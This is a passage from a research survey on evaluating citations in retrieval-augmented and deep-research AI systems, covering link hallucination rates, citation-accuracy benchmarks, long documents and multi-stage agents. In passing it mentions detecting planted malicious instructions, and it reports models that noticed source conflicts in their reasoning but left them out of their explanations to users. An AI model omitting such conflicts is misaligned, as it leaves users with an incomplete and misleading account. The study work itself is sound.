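Unlike a support check, this method can find a passage that the model misread. It can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the planted instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

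Removing a passage and replacing it can lead to different conclusions about whether the model used it. Suppose the model learned in training that a library closes at 4 pm, and the current notice gives the same time. If the developer removes the notice, the model still answers 4 pm, so the notice seems to have had little influence. If the developer changes the notice to 3 pm, the model may answer 3 pm, so the notice seems to have decided the answer. When the model's memory and the passage agree, either could be enough on its own, and the question of which one the model used may have no single answer.

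ContextCite did no better than chance (AUROC 0.51) when Abbas and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-7B to separate claims the model remembered from claims it read in the prompt. It was built to measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output, not which source the model follows when two conflict, which helps explain the result.

The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. Their AUROC averaged 0.79, but mainly because they detected what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could give the correct value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Among the 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The method also requires the disputed number to be specified. When it had to search the whole answer for a suspicious number, its AUROC on the 7B model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

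This is too weak for warning users about individual claims. If missing a remembered claim is *c* times as bad as a false warning, warnings are worthwhile only when their precision exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the warnings must be right, but the best precision for any model was 0.45.

### Who needs to know

A reader who wants to check a claim may need only a passage that supports it. Worledge and colleagues likewise list question answering and fact-checking among the uses that need only corroboration. If the library's notice gives the closing time as 4 pm, that is a good reason to believe it. The notice is just as reliable whether or not the model used it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

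A model that starts from an answer learned in training may cite the one passage that agrees with it and omit others that don't. Checking only the cited passage would miss this, so a developer should also check whether any other retrieved passage contradicts the claim.

Someone who maintains the system also needs to know whether the model used the passage it cited. Suppose the library changes its closing time from 4 pm to 6 pm and updates the notice. A model that had been using the notice will give the new time, but one that had been relying on memory may still answer 4 pm and cite the new notice. Before the change, both gave the same answer with the same correct citation, so no support check could have distinguished them.

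A developer can test whether the model used a cited passage by replacing values in the system's own documents and having the model answer again. The edits should resemble real updates, such as a closing time two hours later, and should change every copy of the fact, including any in titles. The second answer shows directly which value the model uses, but Abbas and colleagues put the computation needed to generate it at roughly a hundred times that of their signal-based method.

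Following the edit is not always best, because the same model will also repeat a document's mistakes, as with the 1967 iPhone. That may be acceptable for facts that should come only from the documents, but for others the developer may prefer a model that reports the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found that models most often followed the conflicting document without registering any conflict. Gemini and the two open models sometimes noted the problem in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

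## Evidence from the open web, long documents and shortened passages

ALCE, FActScore, RAGTruth and RAGChecker compare answers with existing texts, mostly short, that a judge can read. Research agents, such as OpenAI's or Google's Deep Research, run many web searches for a single request and write a long report that cites whole web pages. Some of those pages may not exist, or may be too long to check easily. The agent may have read only a summary of a page, and the page itself may be wrong.

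### Links that lead nowhere

Models can invent web addresses as well as facts. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that eight models with web search and two research agents gave in their answers to 100 research tasks. They also put questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and collected 168,021 links.

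Their program requested each address and, when a request failed, looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link counts as stale if the archive has a copy, because the page must once have existed, and as hallucinated if it has none. The table gives results for five of the ten systems on the research tasks.

| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
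|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across the ten systems, 3.0% to 13.3% of links counted as hallucinated. On ExpertQA, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% in Claude's answers on healthcare and medicine.

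Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as hallucinated. The researchers left out pages that block automated requests, which could hide some invented links, but 99.7% of the blocked pages they tried in a browser were live.

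Together, the two research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight other models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight other models. Two such different agents are too few to show that research agents in general invent more links.

Dead links are easy to find automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but most of a sample of 600 of these were live or blocked. The method needs a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

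### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators then compared every sentence that needed a source with the web pages it cited, using the AIS definition of support.

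On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Citation recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

The engines with less accurate citations tended to be rated more useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. Four engines are too few to establish a rule, but the example shows the same weakness that lets a copied passage score 99 on ALCE.

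### Citation accuracy in research agents

In 2023, annotators took about four minutes to judge each search-engine answer. A research agent's report can contain more than 100 citations, so later studies use a language model as the judge.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, wrote the 100 research tasks that Rao and colleagues later used. Their citation check has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists each statement in the report together with the web address it cites.
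2. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one.
3. A program downloads the text of each page.
4. Gemini decides whether the page supports the statement.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formulas for the two resulting scores:

citation accuracy = supported pairs / all pairs, averaged over the tasks

effective citations = total supported pairs / number of tasks

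Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations per report and Perplexity's averaged 31, but Perplexity's citations were more accurate (90.2% against 81.4%). A statement without a citation affects neither score, so an agent could leave most of its claims uncited and still have perfect accuracy. Du and colleagues compared their ratings of report quality with those of human experts but did not validate the citation judge this way. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both citation scores.

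*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also checks uncited statements. It splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, as judged by GPT-5 from the full text of each page.

In their example, four of an answer's seven citations are to sources that support the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7. The second grid has ten marks for support, and the answer cites four of them, so "citation thoroughness" is 4/10. Thoroughness is stricter than ALCE's recall. If three pages each support a claim and the answer cites one, thoroughness counts the other two as missing citations, although a reader needs only one.

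DeepResearch Bench and DeepTRACE tested agents from the same three companies, with quite different results:

| Agent | Citation accuracy, DeepResearch Bench | Citation accuracy, DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Google Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |

The most accurate agent in one study is well behind in the other. The studies differ in their questions, judges and dates, and the companies may have changed their products in between, so nobody can tell from these figures which agent cites best.

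Some of the DeepTRACE results also need caution. GPT-5's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks, and the program could not read about 15% of the pages. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile with each other. Its average answer has about six citations, so at 58% accuracy three or four of them should support their statements. Yet the paper reports that the sources support only 2.5% of its relevant statements, or less than one supported statement per answer. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

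In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent. A program paired each sentence with its citations, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant. The share that passed the fact check ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little assurance that the page supports the claim.

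The pairing rule may make these scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the others may fail even if the page supports that last sentence. The relevance check also uses only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check has the same limit, it would miss evidence further down.

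Citations became less accurate when models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, including searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. They attribute the decline to information overload. Alternatively, agents with more material may make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Comparing claims of similar difficulty at each limit would help separate the two explanations.

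Annotators make mistakes, so a fixed set of labels for research reports would contain errors, as RAGTruth's labels do. *DeepFact* (2026) therefore publishes each claim with its label and the reasoning behind it, so that others can challenge and correct the label. Its checker, an agent that verifies claims in several steps, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on this benchmark.

### Long documents

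Chen and colleagues report that the texts for RAGTruth's question-answering task average about 1,300 characters and never exceed 2,800. An annotator can read a text of average length in about a minute. Chen and colleagues' own TRIVIA+ includes texts of up to 94,000 characters.

In a long document, it is harder to show that a claim is unsupported than that it is supported. An annotator can confirm a claim by stopping at the first passage that supports it, but to reject one they have to read the whole document and remember it well enough to be sure that no passage or combination of passages supports it. Automatic judges have the same difficulty, and many entailment models can process only a few hundred words at a time. Splitting the document into pieces gets around that limit, but the judge may then miss evidence spread over several pieces.

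Few datasets test error detection in long documents. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which introduces a detector for this purpose, describes existing benchmarks as not requiring long-context reasoning. Its researchers built their own benchmark from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. They had a language model answer questions about the documents, then inserted errors into half of the answers. With this method, annotators don't have to search the documents, but inserted errors may be easier to detect than those models make unprompted, as they were in HaluEval.

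A model can also get a high faithfulness score on long documents without finding anything, because refusing every question would score 100%. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models on facts placed in long texts. When the prompt told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, its faithfulness was highest in the same conditions in which it failed to extract the facts.

### Citing sentences instead of passages

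A citation to a long document helps little if the reader has to search all of it for the evidence. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) number every sentence in the text and ask the model to cite a single sentence or a range, such as sentences 6 to 8. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese, and the average document length in its datasets ranges from about 4,600 to 36,000 words or Chinese characters.

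They adapt ALCE's scores in three ways. GPT-4o replaces the entailment model as judge and can give half a point of recall for partial support. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least part of the statement. An uncited sentence gets full recall if it only introduces or sums up other material.

Under these rules, a model could score well by citing the entire document for every statement. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited extract. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained, LongCite-8B, averaged 85 tokens and had a higher citation F1 (72.0 against 65.6).

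Asking for citations can make answers worse. GPT-4o scored 78.2 for correctness when it only had to answer and 69.4 when it also had to cite sentences. To avoid this in their training data, Zhang and colleagues had a model write each answer first, then find supporting passages and narrow them down to sentences. LongCite-8B, trained on this data, scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the same answers without citations.

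People annotated 1,064 statements and 909 citations to test the judges. GPT-4o agreed with their labels much better than ALCE's entailment model did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 against 0.25 for recall and 0.66 against 0.15 for precision. The precision figures partly reflect the different rules on partial support. Recall is a fairer comparison because Zhang and colleagues counted partial support as no support when measuring it, as ALCE does.

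Short citations can leave out context needed to judge them. GPT-4o generally gave lower scores than humans did because many cited extracts contained phrases such as "he" or "our method" without showing what they referred to. Claims that a program separates from their sentence lose context in the same way.

### Checking against a summary or the original

Some systems shorten the retrieved text before the model reads it, to reduce computation. The model then cites the shortened version, and an evaluator has to decide which text to use as evidence. Suppose a library's notice gives a closing time of 4 pm on Saturdays, and a summarizer reduces it to "The library closes at 4 pm." If the model writes that the library closes at 4 pm every day, the summary appears to support the sentence, but the notice does not.

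In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) scored the same answers both ways. For each piece of a summary, a program picked the ten source sentences that shared the most words with it, and an entailment model kept those it judged to imply the piece. The same model then compared the answer with the kept sentences. The table gives citation precision on 944 ASQA questions and 976 questions about research papers.

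| Text the model read | ASQA: shortened text | ASQA: original | Papers: shortened text | Papers: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | – | 0.51 | – | 0.48 |
| Selected sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Summary | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Text with words deleted | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

Checked against the original passages, summarizing made the citations on ASQA worse, but an evaluator who checked only the summaries would conclude that it had greatly improved them.

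The score of 0.12 does not mean that the sources fail to support 88% of the citations. The program found no match for about three fifths of the summary pieces, and it required a single source sentence to imply the whole piece, so a summary that correctly combines two sentences would fail. The method in the last row only deletes words, yet it also scored low, at 0.10. Deleting words can change the meaning, but the matching procedure probably accounts for part of the drop.

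A second judge, the large entailment model that ALCE uses, gave similar scores of 0.78 and 0.13 on 100 of the ASQA questions, using the source sentences that the first judge had matched. When the second judge also did the matching, the score against the original was 0.14. The gap therefore appears with both judges under this procedure, which makes an error peculiar to the first judge less likely. Its true size is unknown because the matching procedure has limits and nobody compared either judge's verdicts with human ones.

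Selecting whole sentences avoids the matching problem because each sentence keeps a link to its source, but it leaves out some useful sentences. When Mody cut the ASQA passages to about a quarter of their length this way, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the responses fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

### Errors passed from one agent to another

Research agents often shorten their evidence several times. In a typical design, one language model summarizes search results, a second turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Checking the finished report against the web pages can reveal an unsupported sentence, but not which stage introduced it.

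Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, instead compare each stage's output with the text that stage received. For every sentence, a judge asks the following questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the input fully support the sentence? If not, it is a hallucination.
2. Do the parts of the input that have citations support it? If not, the model relied on uncited material.
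3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the model dropped it.
4. Do the inputs with matching citations support the sentence? If not, the model left out a source it needed.

ALCE would give all four cases a recall of 0, even though they need different repairs. The judge chose the same category as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences, so its counts are approximate.

In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. Across the three systems tested, stages that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. The AI-Q stage that summarized all of a search's results together made errors in 62.0% of sentences.

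Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the written notes with extracts copied from the sources. Citation recall rose by about five percentage points and precision by three to seven, with no loss in report quality.

### Well-supported claims from unreliable sources

A claim can pass all these checks and still be false, as with the wrong length for the Harlow Bridge. Readers who find the claim in the cited page therefore still have to decide whether to trust the page.

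Models often repeat errors from retrieved sources. The 2024 benchmark ClashEval tests how models respond to incorrect retrieved text. According to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, it shows that models can replace correct knowledge with the incorrect text more than 60% of the time. Each time, the answer becomes wrong while its support score rises. An outdated page can have the same effect.

An answer to a disputed question can mislead even when every sentence has a good citation. DeepTRACE includes 168 debate questions with loaded wording, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided unless it includes at least one statement for each side. GPT-5's research agent had the highest citation accuracy of the agents tested, yet 54.7% of its answers to these questions were one-sided. When asked about one debate from each side, it agreed with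 the question both times. This measure also has limits, because the evidence on some questions does favour one side.

The kind of source also matters, because a forum comment can fully support a medical claim under the AIS definition. Reddit pages made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations in Rao and colleagues' study, compared with under 1% for the other models. Developers who want to know how much readers can rely on the answers should therefore report the types and dates of cited sources separately from support scores.

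A support score can measure how often readers will find a claim in the page it cites, but not whether another page contradicts the claim. DeepTRACE's grid could help detect contradictions because it already compares every statement with every listed source. Its judge records only support or no support, but a third label for contradiction would show where the sources disagree. The grid would still miss any disagreement with pages the search did not find.
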